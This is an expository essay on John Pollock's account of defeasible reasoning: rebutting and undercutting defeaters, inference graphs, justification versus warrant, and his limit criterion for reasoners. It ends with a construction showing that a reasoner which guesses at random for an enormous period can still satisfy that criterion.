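# Warrant in the limit: judging a reasoner by the conclusions it never retracts, and the problem of arbitrary early conclusions

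## Reasons, defeaters, and the difference between justified and warranted conclusions

In defeasible reasoning, the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as one that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks grey may conclude that it is grey. But the wall may be white and the light dim, and the person should retract the conclusion on learning about the light. H. L. A. Hart introduced the word "defeasible" into philosophy in the late 1940s to describe legal claims that special circumstances can overturn, and Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to the theory of knowledge in 1957. Artificial intelligence researchers arrived at the idea independently around 1980 and called it "nonmonotonic logic". They needed it because programs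 that planned actions had to assume that most things stay as they are.

The American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009) gave one of the fullest accounts of how such reasoning works and built it into a computer program called OSCAR. His account raises the question of how to judge a reasoner that must draw conclusions it may later have to withdraw. Pollock's answer is that the reasoner should eventually accept for good the conclusions that its information supports, and reject for good those that it does not. But a reasoner that guessed at random for an enormous period, and reasoned well only afterwards, would pass the same test. Both the test and this problem depend on what it means for information to support a conclusion once every possible argument has been considered, which takes some technical terms to explain.

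### A reason, its defeater, and a defeater for the defeater

Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of a birdwatcher who has seen a number of swans, all of them white. These observations are a reason to believe that all swans are white, but they do not entail it. If a black swan then turns up in Australia, the birdwatcher must give up the generalisation but has no cause to doubt the earlier observations. For Pollock, this separates defeasible arguments from deductive ones, because nobody can rationally give up the conclusion of a deductive argument while keeping all of its premises.

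A defeater is a consideration that removes the support an argument gives its conclusion, and Pollock recognises two kinds. One kind, the rebutting defeater, is a reason to think the conclusion false. A black swan conclusively rebuts the conclusion that all swans are white, but a rebutting defeater may itself be defeasible. Suppose that no one has seen a black swan, and that Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Although ornithologists sometimes err, his statement is a reason to think the generalisation false, so it rebuts the argument from the observed swans.

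An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the premises and the conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Simon, whom the birdwatcher regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. The birdwatcher can then no longer infer that something is so because Herbert says so. Simon's remark gives no reason to doubt that Herbert made the statement, or to think the statement false, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. The inference from Herbert's statement was the only defeater of the argument from the observed swans, so defeating it reinstates the belief that all swans are white, which is reasonable again.

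Coloured light illustrates the difference between the two kinds of defeater. If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Someone who knows that red lamps are shining on it, and that red lamps can make white things look red, should no longer rely on how it looks. But red objects look red in red light too, as Pollock (2001) points out in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, so the lamps are no evidence that the object is some other colour. Where P is a defeasible reason for Q, an undercutting defeater is any reason to deny that P would not be true unless Q were true. Pollock writes this denial as P ⊗ Q and reads it, for short, as "P does not guarantee Q".

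Rebutting works in both directions, so if Herbert's testimony is a reason against the generalisation, the white swans are also a reason against what Herbert said. Undercutting does not, since nothing Herbert says about swans bears on what Simon says about Herbert. Pollock introduced the distinction in a 1970 paper. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock’s work on the computational study of argument*, suggest that it may have been the most important idea he brought to research on nonmonotonic reasoning. They also stress that, throughout his work, only defeasible inferences have defeaters. A deductive step has none, so anyone who doubts its conclusion has to question the premises.

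Besides induction and testimony, defeasible reasons include what Pollock calls the statistical syllogism, in which one defeasibly infers "this is a B" from "this is an A, and an A is very probably a B". They also include the presumption that things stay as they were. Someone who reads 2:45 on one clock tower, turns round, reads 2:45 on another, and reports that the clocks agree is assuming that the first clock has not jumped in the meantime. Pollock argues that nobody could have learned this presumption from experience, because learning that objects tend to keep their properties requires recognising the same object later, and people recognise objects largely by the properties they have kept. If he is right, any reasoner that pieces together a picture of the world from separate glimpses must start with some defeasible inferences built in, and having to withdraw conclusions is a normal part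 of reasoning well.

### How an inference graph settles what to believe

A reasoner can construct an argument without believing its conclusion. The birdwatcher has constructed an argument that not all swans are white but, after hearing Simon, does not believe the conclusion. To keep construction separate from belief, Pollock puts all the arguments a reasoner has built so far into a single inference graph. The nodes are the reasoner's inputs and the conclusions it has drawn. Support links run from premises to the conclusions the reasoner infers from them, and defeat links run from a defeater to the conclusion or inference it defeats. The inputs are what the reasoner starts from, which for Pollock means perception in a broad sense.

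Four rules then look like the natural way to sort the contents of the graph:

- A conclusion is undefeated if it is an input or if at least one undefeated argument supports it, and not otherwise.
- An argument is undefeated if every inference in it is undefeated, and not otherwise.
- If some undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of an argument's inferences, that argument is defeated.
- If no undefeated argument supports such a defeater, the argument is undefeated.

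The swan example contains three arguments. The calculation begins with the argument from Simon's testimony, which is undefeated because it has no defeaters. Its conclusion undercuts the inference from Herbert's testimony, so the argument from Herbert's testimony is defeated. That argument supplied the only defeater for the generalisation from the observed swans, so the argument for the generalisation is undefeated, and so is its conclusion that all swans are white.

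When two arguments defeat each other, the calculation has no starting point. Suppose Jones walks into a windowless room and says that it is raining, then Smith, who is just as reliable, comes in and says that it is not. The rules allow two ways of marking this graph, each with one report undefeated and the other defeated. In the mid-1990s, Pollock proposed counting an argument as undefeated only if it is undefeated on every marking that covers as much of the graph as the rules permit. Neither report meets this condition, so a person with no other evidence should believe neither that it is raining nor that it is not. If Jones were much more reliable than Smith, Jones's report would be undefeated, although Pollock changed his mind more than once about how to build the strength of reasons into the theory.

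Some computer scientists preferred "credulous" reasoners, which settle a tie between conclusions by picking one at random. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, rejects this practice because it confuses belief with action. Choosing at random between two equally good picnic sites is sensible, because either is better than no picnic. But a doctor whose evidence is tied between two diseases should not pick one at random and treat it if both are mild when left alone and the wrong treatment would do grave harm. A reasoner that picked a belief at random and then acted on it could not tell these situations apart. Pollock concludes that the reasoner's beliefs should reflect the tie, and that it should choose at random, if at all, only when deciding what to do.

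Pollock defends his rules by arguing that they give the right verdict wherever intuitions are clear, and he revised them when they did not. Prakken and Horty trace these revisions from 1987 to 2009. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolfgang Spohn objected that this leaves the theory with no normative standard beyond ad hoc intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to individual cases. The objection has some force against any particular set of rules, but less against the distinction between justified and warranted conclusions, which needs only some rule for determining which conclusions in a graph are undefeated.

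### Two ways to lose a conclusion

A reasoner can lose a conclusion by receiving new information or by thinking further about information it already has. When Herbert speaks up or a black swan appears, the graph gains an input. A detective may have two witness statements and a railway timetable for a week before working out from the timetable that the statements cannot both be true. The detective has received no new input, but has constructed a new argument whose conclusion defeats something the detective had accepted.

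Pollock (2007), in *OSCAR*, calls reasoning "doubly defeasible" when its conclusions can be lost through either new information or further reasoning, and complains that most of the literature has attended only to new information. His labels for the two kinds of loss can confuse readers because they differ between his texts. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* (2000) calls loss through new information "diachronic" and loss through further reasoning "synchronic", but he reverses the two terms in his 2008 account of the swans.

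The second danger remains even if the reasoner receives no new information. Pollock observes that no sophisticated reasoner ever finishes reasoning. This is true even of one that only deduces consequences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", because there are always more consequences to derive. If the reasoner also draws defeasible conclusions, a theorem it has not yet derived may be the negation of one of them.

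### Justified at a stage, and warranted

We can now define "justified" and "warranted" exactly. Let I be a fixed set of inputs, and let stage n be the point at which the reasoner has taken n steps of reasoning. Gₙ is the inference graph that the reasoner has built from I by stage n, and G is the ideal graph that contains every argument anyone could build from I with the same rules of inference.

- A conclusion is *justified at stage n* if it is undefeated relative to Gₙ.
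- A proposition is *warranted* if it is undefeated relative to G.

Pollock describes warrant as "justification in the limit", and the set of warranted propositions as the target of defeasible reasoning. Warrant depends only on the inputs and the rules of inference, whereas justification also depends on how far the reasoner has got and the order in which it built its arguments. Two reasoners with the same information and rules may therefore disagree at every stage about what is justified, though the same propositions are warranted for both. The definitions also distinguish two ways of losing a conclusion. New information changes I, and with it the target, while further reasoning changes only what the reasoner currently counts as justified.

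A proposition can have either status without the other. It may be warranted long before it is justified, because nobody has yet constructed the argument for it. Fermat's last theorem is an example, which Prakken and Horty report that Pollock used to argue that degrees of justification do not behave like probabilities. As a necessary truth, the theorem would always have had probability 1, yet mathematicians were more justified in believing it after Andrew Wiles proved it than before. If the proof was available from what they already accepted, the theorem was warranted for them all along. A conclusion may also be justified now but unwarranted, because the part of G that the reasoner has not reached contains a defeater.

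Warrant is not defined in terms of a sequence of stages, so the phrase "in the limit" can mislead. Suppose a birdwatcher has heard both the swan reports and Herbert's denial, generalises from the swans, and then derives theorems of arithmetic forever. "All swans are white" will be justified for this birdwatcher at every later stage, because the argument from Herbert's testimony never enters the graph, but the conclusion may still be unwarranted. Its status across the stages will settle on its status in the ideal graph only if the reasoner eventually constructs the relevant arguments.

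Warrant in this sense also does not guarantee truth. A European who had seen only white swans, and had heard nothing to the contrary, could be warranted in believing, wrongly, that all swans are white. Pollock's use of the word therefore differs from the one many philosophers know from Alvin Plantinga. For Plantinga (1993), in *Warrant*, the word means whatever distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief. His chapter on Pollock, *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism*, gives a case where the two senses differ. Someone looks at a red ball and believes that it is red, without knowing that a red light is shining on it and would make it look red even if it were white. The belief is true and justified but is not knowledge, so it lacks enough of Plantinga's warrant. If nothing in the person's information indicates the red light, no possible argument from that information defeats the belief, so it is warranted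 in Pollock's sense. Pollock's closest notion to Plantinga's warrant is objective justification, which is roughly a justification that would survive the addition of further truths. Koons (2025), in *John Pollock’s System*, uses "warranted" more loosely, for a node that is undefeated relative to whatever graph is under discussion. In the terms used here, that would make the node only justified.

The swan example, with one addition, can show a conclusion changing status while the inputs stay fixed. Suppose the birdwatcher's notebook contains all of the following from the start: the sightings of white swans; Herbert's statement that not all swans are white; Simon's statement that Herbert is incompetent; a letter in which Simon explains that he formed this opinion from a dreadful field guide Herbert wrote, and gives the guide's year of publication; and Herbert's date of birth. The birdwatcher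 receives no further information and works through the notebook one argument at a time. All the reasons are equally strong.

| Stage | Argument the birdwatcher adds | Effect on the graph | Is "all swans are white" justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The observed swans were white, so all swans are white | No defeater yet | Yes |
| 2 | Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, so not all are | The two conclusions rebut each other | No |
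| 3 | Simon says that Herbert is incompetent, so Herbert's word does not guarantee the point about swans | The argument from Herbert's testimony is defeated | Yes |
| 4 | The field guide came out before Herbert was born, so Simon has confused him with someone else | The argument from Simon's testimony is defeated, and Herbert's counts again | No |

At stage 4 the birdwatcher, like the person who heard Jones and Smith, has equally good arguments on both sides and should withhold belief. If the notebook yields no other relevant argument, neither "all swans are white" nor its denial is warranted, and stage 4 is the question's settling time, the stage after which the verdict no longer changes.

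The birdwatcher cannot tell from the graph whether a conclusion's status will last. At stage 3 the conclusion was undefeated relative to every argument built so far, and nothing in the graph showed that its status would change at stage 4. Nothing shows that the change at stage 4 is the last one either. To know that, the birdwatcher would have to know that no further relevant argument exists. No general procedure can establish this for a reasoner equipped with first-order logic, so no such reasoner can produce all the warranted conclusions and only those.

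## The case for judging a reasoner by where it settles

Pollock's test, which we can call the limit criterion, judges a reasoner by what it ends up accepting and rejecting for good. It replaces a stricter test that deductive reasoners can pass. Designers of programs that reason in first-order logic usually want a program to be able to derive everything that follows from its premises and to derive nothing else. Pollock reports that work on automated defeasible reasoning has generally set a similar standard, asking a reasoner for all the warranted conclusions and only those. He argues that no defeasible reasoner equipped with first-order logic can meet this standard.

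### What a machine can list

A machine can check whether a string of symbols is a proof in first-order logic. It can therefore run through all finite strings, shortest first, and write down the conclusion of every string that is a proof. By the completeness theorem, every valid conclusion has a proof, so it eventually appears on the list, and nothing else does. Logicians call a set "recursively enumerable" if a machine can list its members in this way.

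Pollock says that an algorithm can approximate these sets from below. Let A be the set of valid conclusions, and let Aᵢ be the finite set that the algorithm has listed after i steps. Each Aᵢ contains all the earlier ones, and A is their union. The list is incomplete at every stage, but it contains no mistakes, so the algorithm never has to remove anything.

Someone watching such a list will eventually see any given theorem, but a formula that has not appeared after a million steps may still appear later. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every formula, whether it is a theorem. It follows that no machine can list the non-theorems. If one could, we could decide whether any formula is a theorem by running that machine alongside the one that lists the theorems and waiting for the formula to appear on one list or the other.

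### Why no machine can list the warranted conclusions

Suppose a usually reliable travel writer says that a certain villager shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. This is a defeasible reason to believe that there is such a barber. But he would shave himself if and only if he did not, which is impossible. The denial of the report is therefore a theorem of first-order logic. A reasoner can derive it without knowing anything about the village, and it conclusively rebuts the writer's statement.

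In an imaginary, endless guidebook, the same writer describes one village after another. Each entry asserts a sentence of first-order logic about its own village, every sentence of first-order logic gets an entry, and no entry bears on any other. The writer's word is a defeasible reason to believe each entry, and only a proof of the entry's denial could defeat it. An entry is then warranted exactly when its denial is not a theorem. A machine that listed the warranted conclusions would therefore give us a way to list the non-theorems mechanically, which Church's theorem rules out.

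Raymond Reiter and David Israel both observed in 1980 that the warranted conclusions are not, in general, recursively enumerable. Pollock gives a short argument for this, which uses only the fact that P cannot be warranted if not-P is a theorem. The guidebook adds the converse, that an entry is warranted if its denial is not a theorem, and a full proof needs both. The result does not hold for every reasoner. If a reasoner has no defeasible reasons, for example, a machine can list its warranted conclusions.

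A reasoner with an argument for P could wait to accept P until it had ruled out every defeater. It might then wait forever, even when P is warranted, because no method can confirm, for every harmless entry in the guidebook, that the entry can't be disproved. If it instead accepted P without waiting, it would sometimes accept an unwarranted conclusion like the impossible barber.

Pollock still requires a reasoner to accept everything warranted and nothing unwarranted, but he does not require it to be right at every stage. Either requirement alone would be too weak. A reasoner that accepted only what it had proved safe would accept nothing unwarranted, but so would one that accepted nothing at all. A reasoner that accepted the conclusion of every argument it built would eventually accept everything warranted, but it would never retract its conclusion about the barber.

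Another option is to use a weaker language. Propositional logic has "and", "or" and "not" but cannot generalise over individuals. A sentence built from n simple sentences allows 2ⁿ combinations of truth and falsehood, and a machine can check them all, so it can rule out a proof of not-P before it accepts P. Pollock wrote in 2008 that every automated defeasible reasoner except OSCAR was limited to languages of roughly this strength. He designed OSCAR, so he was not a neutral judge, but the limitation he describes is real. A reasoner restricted to propositional logic cannot infer from "all swans are white" that the next swan it meets will be white.

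Pollock's main reason why an agent should not wait for its reasoning to end is that beliefs have to guide action. If reasoning never ends, an agent that waits for it to end will never act, so it has to act on whatever is justified at the time. It will sometimes do things it would not have done if it could have thought longer. Pollock compares these mistakes to the ones an agent makes because it has not observed something relevant, and he denies that either kind shows that the agent is irrational.

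### The two clauses

Pollock states the limit criterion for a reasoner with a given set of inputs:

1. If P is warranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage at which P is justified and stays justified.
2. If P is unwarranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage at which P is unjustified and stays unjustified.

Each question has its own settling time. The clauses allow that time to be arbitrarily late and the verdict to change any finite number of times before it.

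The criterion also explains why even a good reasoner has to retract conclusions. Suppose a machine satisfied both clauses and never retracted anything. It would accept every conclusion permanently, so by the second clause it would accept only warranted conclusions, and by the first clause it would accept all of them. The machine would therefore produce a list of the warranted conclusions, which is generally impossible in a rich language. Any machine that satisfies the criterion in such a language must sometimes withdraw a conclusion it has accepted, even if no new information arrives.

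Pollock presents this as the most we can require of a defeasible reasoner, but the argument shows only that a complete and faultless list is too much to require. We may still be able to set requirements for what the reasoner does before it settles. Without some further requirement, a reasoner that guessed at random until a very late stage could satisfy both clauses.

Pollock also gives a formula. Let A now be the set of warranted conclusions, and let Aᵢ be the set of conclusions that are justified after i steps of reasoning. Then

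A = ⋃ᵢ ⋂_{j>i} Aⱼ

The intersection contains the conclusions that are justified at every stage after stage i. The union over all i contains the conclusions that are justified at every stage from some point on. These are the stably accepted conclusions, and the formula equates them with the warranted ones.

The formula is slightly weaker than the two clauses. Imagine a reasoner that accepts an unwarranted conclusion at every even stage and drops it at every odd one. It never stably accepts the conclusion, so the formula can still hold, but the second clause fails because the reasoner never rejects the conclusion for good. To express both clauses we need a second equation as well:

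A = ⋂ᵢ ⋃_{j>i} Aⱼ

Here the right-hand side contains every conclusion that is justified at infinitely many stages. If both equations hold, every such conclusion is warranted, and every warranted conclusion is justified at all stages from some point on.

Pollock compares the sequence of sets to a wobbling soap bubble. At each moment the bubble leaves out part of its final volume and takes in some space outside it, and the difference shrinks as the wobbling dies down. The comparison fits each question taken separately, but the total number of mistakes need not shrink. Suppose the questions are numbered, and at stage n a reasoner has the right verdict on questions 1 to n, the wrong verdict on questions n + 1 to 2n, and no verdict yet on the rest. It then has n wrong verdicts at stage n, and this number grows without limit. Yet every question eventually settles correctly (the verdict on question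 100, for example, is wrong only from stage 50 to stage 99), so the reasoner satisfies both clauses.

### A toy reasoner

The guidebook gives us a reasoner simple enough to follow from start to finish. To deal with an entry P, it works as follows:

- At stage 0, it accepts P on the writer's word.
- At stage n, it examines the nth string in the list of all finite strings of symbols.
- If that string is a proof of not-P, it retracts P and never accepts it again. Otherwise it leaves its verdict alone and goes on to the next string.

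Suppose P is the report of the impossible barber. The first proof that he cannot exist appears somewhere on the list, say as the kth string. The reasoner believes in him until stage k and disbelieves in him afterwards, so the settling time is k. Now suppose P is the report of a villager who shaves everyone who does not shave himself, and possibly some others. This report contains no contradiction, because the villager may shave himself. The reasoner correctly accepts it at stage 0 and never retracts it, though it goes on looking for a disproof forever.

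At any stage before k, the reasoner has accepted both reports and disproved neither. A person can see which of these two short reports is contradictory. By Church's theorem, though, no mechanical method can do this for every entry, and no algorithm can compute from an entry how long the search must run. The reasoner still satisfies both clauses for the whole guidebook.

The toy reasoner retracts each entry at most once. A reasoner needs more changes if the defeaters are themselves defeasible. The birdwatcher, for example, accepted that all swans are white, withdrew the conclusion, reinstated it and withdrew it again. *How to reason defeasibly* (1992), where Pollock set out his criterion of adequacy, allows for indefinitely many cycles of retraction and reinstatement. "Indefinitely many" has to mean that no fixed number is enough for all questions, since infinitely many changes on a single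 question would violate the criterion.

OSCAR follows the same plan with a much larger stock of reasons, and builds arguments without first checking that they are safe. Pollock's patent, *Architecture for an artificial agent that reasons defeasibly*, describes a "flag-based" reasoner that marks a conclusion as defeated and keeps reasoning from it. The program may give defeated conclusions lower priority, but it does not discard them. This suits the limit criterion, because a conclusion defeated now may be undefeated in the ideal graph, and the reasoner will then need the arguments that depend on it.

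### Sets that a machine can decide in the limit

The idea of an algorithm that may change its answer predates Pollock's work. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each published a version in 1965, Putnam as "trial and error predicates" and Gold as "limiting recursion". The algorithm gives one answer after another to a yes-or-no question. It may change its answer only finitely many times and must end up with the right one, but it need not indicate when it has reached its final answer. A set is limit-decidable if some algorithm answers every question of the form "is x in the set?" in this way.

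Logicians call the same sets Δ2 ("delta two"), for a reason that the two clauses make visible. If the verdicts of an algorithm settle correctly, then

- x is in A if and only if there is an n such that, for every i > n, x is in Aᵢ;
- x is not in A if and only if there is an n such that, for every i > n, x is not in Aᵢ.

A set is Δ2 if we can state membership and non-membership each in the form "there is an n such that, for every i, R(n, i) holds", where R is a relation that a machine can check for any given n and i. Every limit-decidable set is therefore Δ2.

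The converse also holds. Given a Δ2 set and an item x, we can list candidate values of n, some as evidence that x is in the set and others as evidence that it is not. At each stage, the algorithm tests the candidates against a few more values of i and gives the answer supported by the first candidate on the list that has not yet failed. Only the correct side has a candidate that never fails. All the candidates listed before the first such candidate eventually fail, and after the last of them does, the answer is correct and never changes.

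Pollock places Δ2 in what he calls the "hyperarithmetic hierarchy". The standard name is the arithmetical hierarchy, though his argument does not depend on the name. The arithmetical hierarchy classifies sets by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" their definitions need. The hyperarithmetical hierarchy extends it through infinitely many further levels.

Both the theorems and the non-theorems of first-order logic are limit-decidable, as the toy reasoner shows by outputting "not a theorem" until it finds a proof. But some sets are not limit-decidable, such as the set of computer programs that eventually halt on every input. If the set of warranted conclusions were that complicated, no machine could satisfy the limit criterion, and Pollock would have replaced one impossible demand with another. He therefore needed to prove that a reasoner could satisfy the criterion.

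### What the proof of adequacy has to assume

Pollock's terms for success by this standard are "d.e.-adequate" and "i.d.e.-adequate". The "d.e." is presumably modelled on "r.e." (recursively enumerable), with "defeasibly" replacing "recursively", and the "i." presumably stands for "interest-driven". OSCAR is interest-driven because it reasons backwards from the questions it has been set as well as forwards from what it already believes. Such a reasoner may never construct an argument for a warranted conclusion that has no bearing on its questions, so it is fair to apply the first clause only to conclusions that do bear on them.

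In *How to reason defeasibly*, Pollock announced a reasoner that was complete for first-order logic and provably i.d.e.-adequate "subject to certain realistic assumptions". Prakken and Horty refer readers to his book *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) for the details of his notion of adequacy. Pollock later wrote that he had shown in the book that the warranted conclusions form a Δ2 set if the reasoner's defeasible reasons are "well behaved".

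We can work out from the definitions what any such assumptions must guarantee. First, a machine must be able to recognise when a reason applies and to calculate which conclusions are undefeated in a finite inference graph. Pollock's rules for finite graphs make this calculation possible, because a machine can try every way of marking the graph.

The reasoner must also eventually consider every relevant argument. In the architecture that Pollock patented, inferences wait in a queue whose order depends on how strong they are and how much interest the reasoner has in them. If stronger inferences kept arriving and always went to the front, a weaker one could wait forever, even if it led to the only defeater of something the reasoner believed. The ordering must therefore ensure that the reasoner eventually reaches every inference in the queue.

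Finally, the verdicts the reasoner gets from its finite graphs must approach the verdict of the ideal graph. This requirement is the hardest to guarantee, and a reasoner can fail it even if it builds every possible argument.

### An endless chain of defeaters

Pollock sometimes explained warrant by where reasoning ends up rather than by the ideal graph. In a passage quoted in *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2013), he calls a proposition warranted if an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and resources "would ultimately be led to believe" it. *Cognitive Carpentry* distinguishes warrant from ideal warrant, and a distinction of this sort is necessary because the two accounts can give different results. If we reserve "warranted" for conclusions that stand in the ideal graph, we can ask whether a reasoner that builds every possible argument will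 stably accept exactly those conclusions.

Suppose a birdwatcher inherits an endless series of letters, each by a different writer. The first writer claims that all swans are white. The second claims that the first is incompetent, the third claims that the second is incompetent, and so on. The inputs need not be infinite, because one general sentence in a trustworthy catalogue could describe the whole series. Each letter gives the birdwatcher an argument, each argument after the first undercuts the one before it, and nothing else bears on the matter. The birdwatcher considers the letters in order.

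| Letters considered so far | Letters whose arguments are undefeated | Is "all swans are white" justified? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | No |
| 1 to 3 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 1 to 4 | 2 and 4 | No |

The latest letter the birdwatcher has read always stands, because the birdwatcher has not yet read the one that attacks it. Counting back from that letter, the earlier ones are alternately rejected and left standing. The verdict on the swans therefore changes with every letter and never settles.

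The ideal graph has no last letter from which to start the calculation. The rules allow two complete markings, one in which the odd-numbered letters are undefeated and one in which the even-numbered letters are. Under Pollock's rule from the mid-1990s, an argument supports a warranted conclusion only if it is undefeated in both markings, so none of the letters does.

His earlier rule, from 1987, gives the same result. As Prakken and Horty explain it, the rule works through a series of levels. Every argument that does not defeat itself is "in" at level 0, and an argument is in at any later level if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. An argument is ultimately undefeated if it is in at every level from some point on. With the letters, every argument is in at level 0, none is in at level 1, all are in again at level 2, and so on. No argument stays in, so none is ultimately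 undefeated.

Under either rule, "all swans are white" is unwarranted. The second clause requires the birdwatcher to reject the claim permanently at some stage, and the birdwatcher never does.

Reading the letters in a different order can make the result worse. Suppose the birdwatcher reads letter 1, then 3, then 2, then 5, then 4, and continues in the same pattern. Each even-numbered letter now arrives after the next-numbered letter has discredited its writer. The argument from letter 1 is therefore undefeated at every stage, and the birdwatcher stably accepts that all swans are white, even though this conclusion is unwarranted and the birdwatcher eventually builds every possible argument.

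No order of reading avoids the problem. Once the birdwatcher has read letters 1 and 2, exactly one of them is undefeated at every stage, because letter 2 is the only thing that can defeat letter 1. But neither letter supports a warranted conclusion, so the birdwatcher would have to reject both permanently, which none of the finite graphs allows.

This affects how we should understand Pollock's claim that a reasoner can satisfy the two clauses if the warranted conclusions form a Δ2 set. The set of letters that support warranted conclusions is empty, which is as simple as a set can be, and a machine told to reject every letter would get every answer right. But a reasoner of Pollock's type cannot do so here, because it accepts whatever is undefeated in its current graph. For OSCAR, then, the set of warranted conclusions must not only be limit-decidable, but the verdicts of the finite graphs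 must also converge on it.

A reasoner might do better if it could reason about the pattern of the letters as a whole. Baroni and colleagues show how to describe certain infinite sets of arguments with a finite automaton, a simple machine that recognises strings of symbols, and an expression that specifies which arguments attack which. For these sets, they give algorithms that answer several standard questions about which arguments to accept, without building the arguments one by one. Their method depends on the set having a regular pattern, which an arbitrary body of arguments may not have.

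### Conditions under which the verdicts settle

Excluding endless chains does not guarantee that verdicts settle. Suppose a register contains infinitely many complaints that a witness is unreliable, and each complaint comes with a reply showing that the complainant has confused the witness with someone else. The longest chain has three arguments: the witness's testimony, a complaint and its reply. In the ideal graph, every complaint is defeated, so the testimony is warranted. But a reasoner that always considers a complaint before its reply will retract and reinstate the testimony infinitely often. Its verdict never settles, and this time the first clause fails. If the reasoner considered each reply before the complaint it answers, the testimony would stay justified.

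Neither case can arise if each argument has only finitely many defeaters and no chain of different arguments, each defeating the one before, goes on forever. By a mathematical result called König's lemma, only finitely many arguments can then affect the status of any given argument, whether they defeat it directly, defeat its defeaters, or are further back in a chain of defeaters. If a conclusion also has only finitely many arguments in its favour, a reasoner that never postpones an inference forever will eventually have built every argument that bears on it. Under Pollock's rules, other arguments make no difference to the conclusion's status, so from then on its status is the same as in the ideal graph. The limit criterion is satisfied, and the stably accepted conclusions are exactly the warranted ones.

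The second condition permits circles of defeat, such as the disagreement between Jones and Smith about the rain, because a circle contains only finitely many arguments. The first condition is too strict if taken literally. In first-order logic, anything that has one proof has infinitely many, since we can always add a redundant step, so the impossible barber has infinitely many defeaters. The extra proofs do no harm, because the first one settles the question. A realistic version of the condition would therefore count only arguments that can still make a difference. This is a substantial assumption about the reasoner's subject matter and its stock of reasons, and a designer would have to check it for each new kind of defeasible reason.

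Infinite sets of arguments can arise from ordinary assumptions. Baroni and colleagues note that Pollock's own treatment of the presumption that things stay as they were can involve a separate argument for each of infinitely many moments. They also report that Gerard Vreeswijk, who studied infinite sequences of arguments, found that some desirable properties of the limit may fail when there are infinitely many arguments. He left this as an open problem, and as far as they knew in 2013, it was still unsolved. They also cite a proof about several independent agents arguing with one another. If agents can join freely and communicate without restriction, no algorithm can guarantee that the statuses of the arguments will stabilise. This result goes beyond the limit criterion, which holds the inputs fixed, but it shows how much the criterion depends on that restriction.

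Designers of working systems have usually dealt with endless chains by forbidding them. Defeasible Logic Programming, one such system, restricts the sequences of defeaters it will consider so that they cannot continue forever. Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter's account of argument based on classical logic similarly requires each new counterargument to use a premise that has not already appeared in the dispute above it. This rule reduces the chicken-and-egg dilemma to a chain of two arguments, although Besnard and Hunter say the underlying argument remains infinite and unresolved. Cutting off the birdwatcher's letters would also produce a settled verdict, but it would depend on where the cut came. After an odd number of letters, the verdict would be that all swans are white, but after an even number the birdwatcher would have no reason to think so.

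## The reasoner that guesses for an enormous period

Suppose that verdicts do settle, so that some reasoner R satisfies both clauses of the limit criterion for a fixed set of inputs. We can use R to build a second reasoner that also satisfies both clauses but behaves terribly for as long as we like. It decides every question by tossing a coin until some very late stage N, and then gives the same verdicts as R.

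### The construction and the proof

At each stage, a reasoner either accepts a proposition P or rejects it. Rejecting P here means only not accepting it, so a reasoner that rejects "it is raining" need not accept "it is not raining". Let R(P, n) be R's verdict on P at stage n. The guessing reasoner, which we can call G, follows three rules:

- On taking up P, G tosses a fair coin. It accepts P if the coin lands heads and rejects P if it lands tails.
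- G keeps this verdict until stage N.
- At every stage n from N onwards, G's verdict on P is R(P, n).

Let P be any proposition. Because R satisfies the criterion, there is a stage s from which R's verdict on P is correct and no longer changes. Let m be the later of s and N. From stage m onwards, G has stopped guessing and agrees with R, whose verdict on P is correct. So from m onwards, G always accepts P if P is warranted and always rejects it if P is unwarranted. Since this holds for every P, G satisfies both clauses.

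The proof would still work if, instead of flipping a coin before stage N, G accepted everything, accepted nothing, or gave the opposite of R's verdict. The last policy is worse than guessing, because it makes G wrong about every question that R had already settled. Each clause concerns only what is true from some stage on, so nothing a reasoner does before stage N affects whether it satisfies the clause. Rules of induction that converge on the right answer after arbitrary early estimates raise the same difficulty.

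Suppose N is 10²⁰ and G gets 1,000 yes-or-no questions, all of which R settles within the first second. A computer that takes a billion steps a second needs 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,170 years, to reach stage N. A fair coin gives the right answer half the time, whatever the right answers are, so G will get about 500 questions wrong (between roughly 470 and 530, with about 95% probability). Those answers stay wrong for the whole 3,170 years, and then all 1,000 are right. If G tossed the coin again at every step, it would get different questions wrong at different times, but about 500 would still be wrong at any moment.

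We can design G to run R in the background while it guesses, or to start R only at stage N. If G starts R at stage N, every settling time is N steps later than R's. If R runs in the background, G can adopt R's current conclusions as soon as it stops guessing, but its earlier guessing seems even worse. For example, G could believe in the impossible barber for three thousand years because of a coin flip, even though it already had a proof that he does not exist.

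### Guessing question by question

After some stage, none of G's verdicts is a guess, but the criterion does not require such a stage. We can number all the sentences of a language, so we can define a second reasoner, H, that takes up question k at stage k. H tosses a coin, keeps the resulting verdict until stage 10ᵏ, and then follows R on that question. The earlier proof still works with 10ᵏ in place of N. H settles question k correctly by stage 10ᵏ or by the stage at which R settles it, whichever is later, so H satisfies both clauses.

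| Stage | Running time at a billion steps a second | Questions H has taken up | Questions on which H has stopped guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | A millionth of a second | 1,000 | 3 |
| 10⁹ | One second | A billion | 9 |
| 10¹⁸ | 32 years | 10¹⁸ | 18 |
| 10²⁰ | 3,170 years | 10²⁰ | 20 |
| 10²⁶ | 3.2 billion years | 10²⁶ | 26 |

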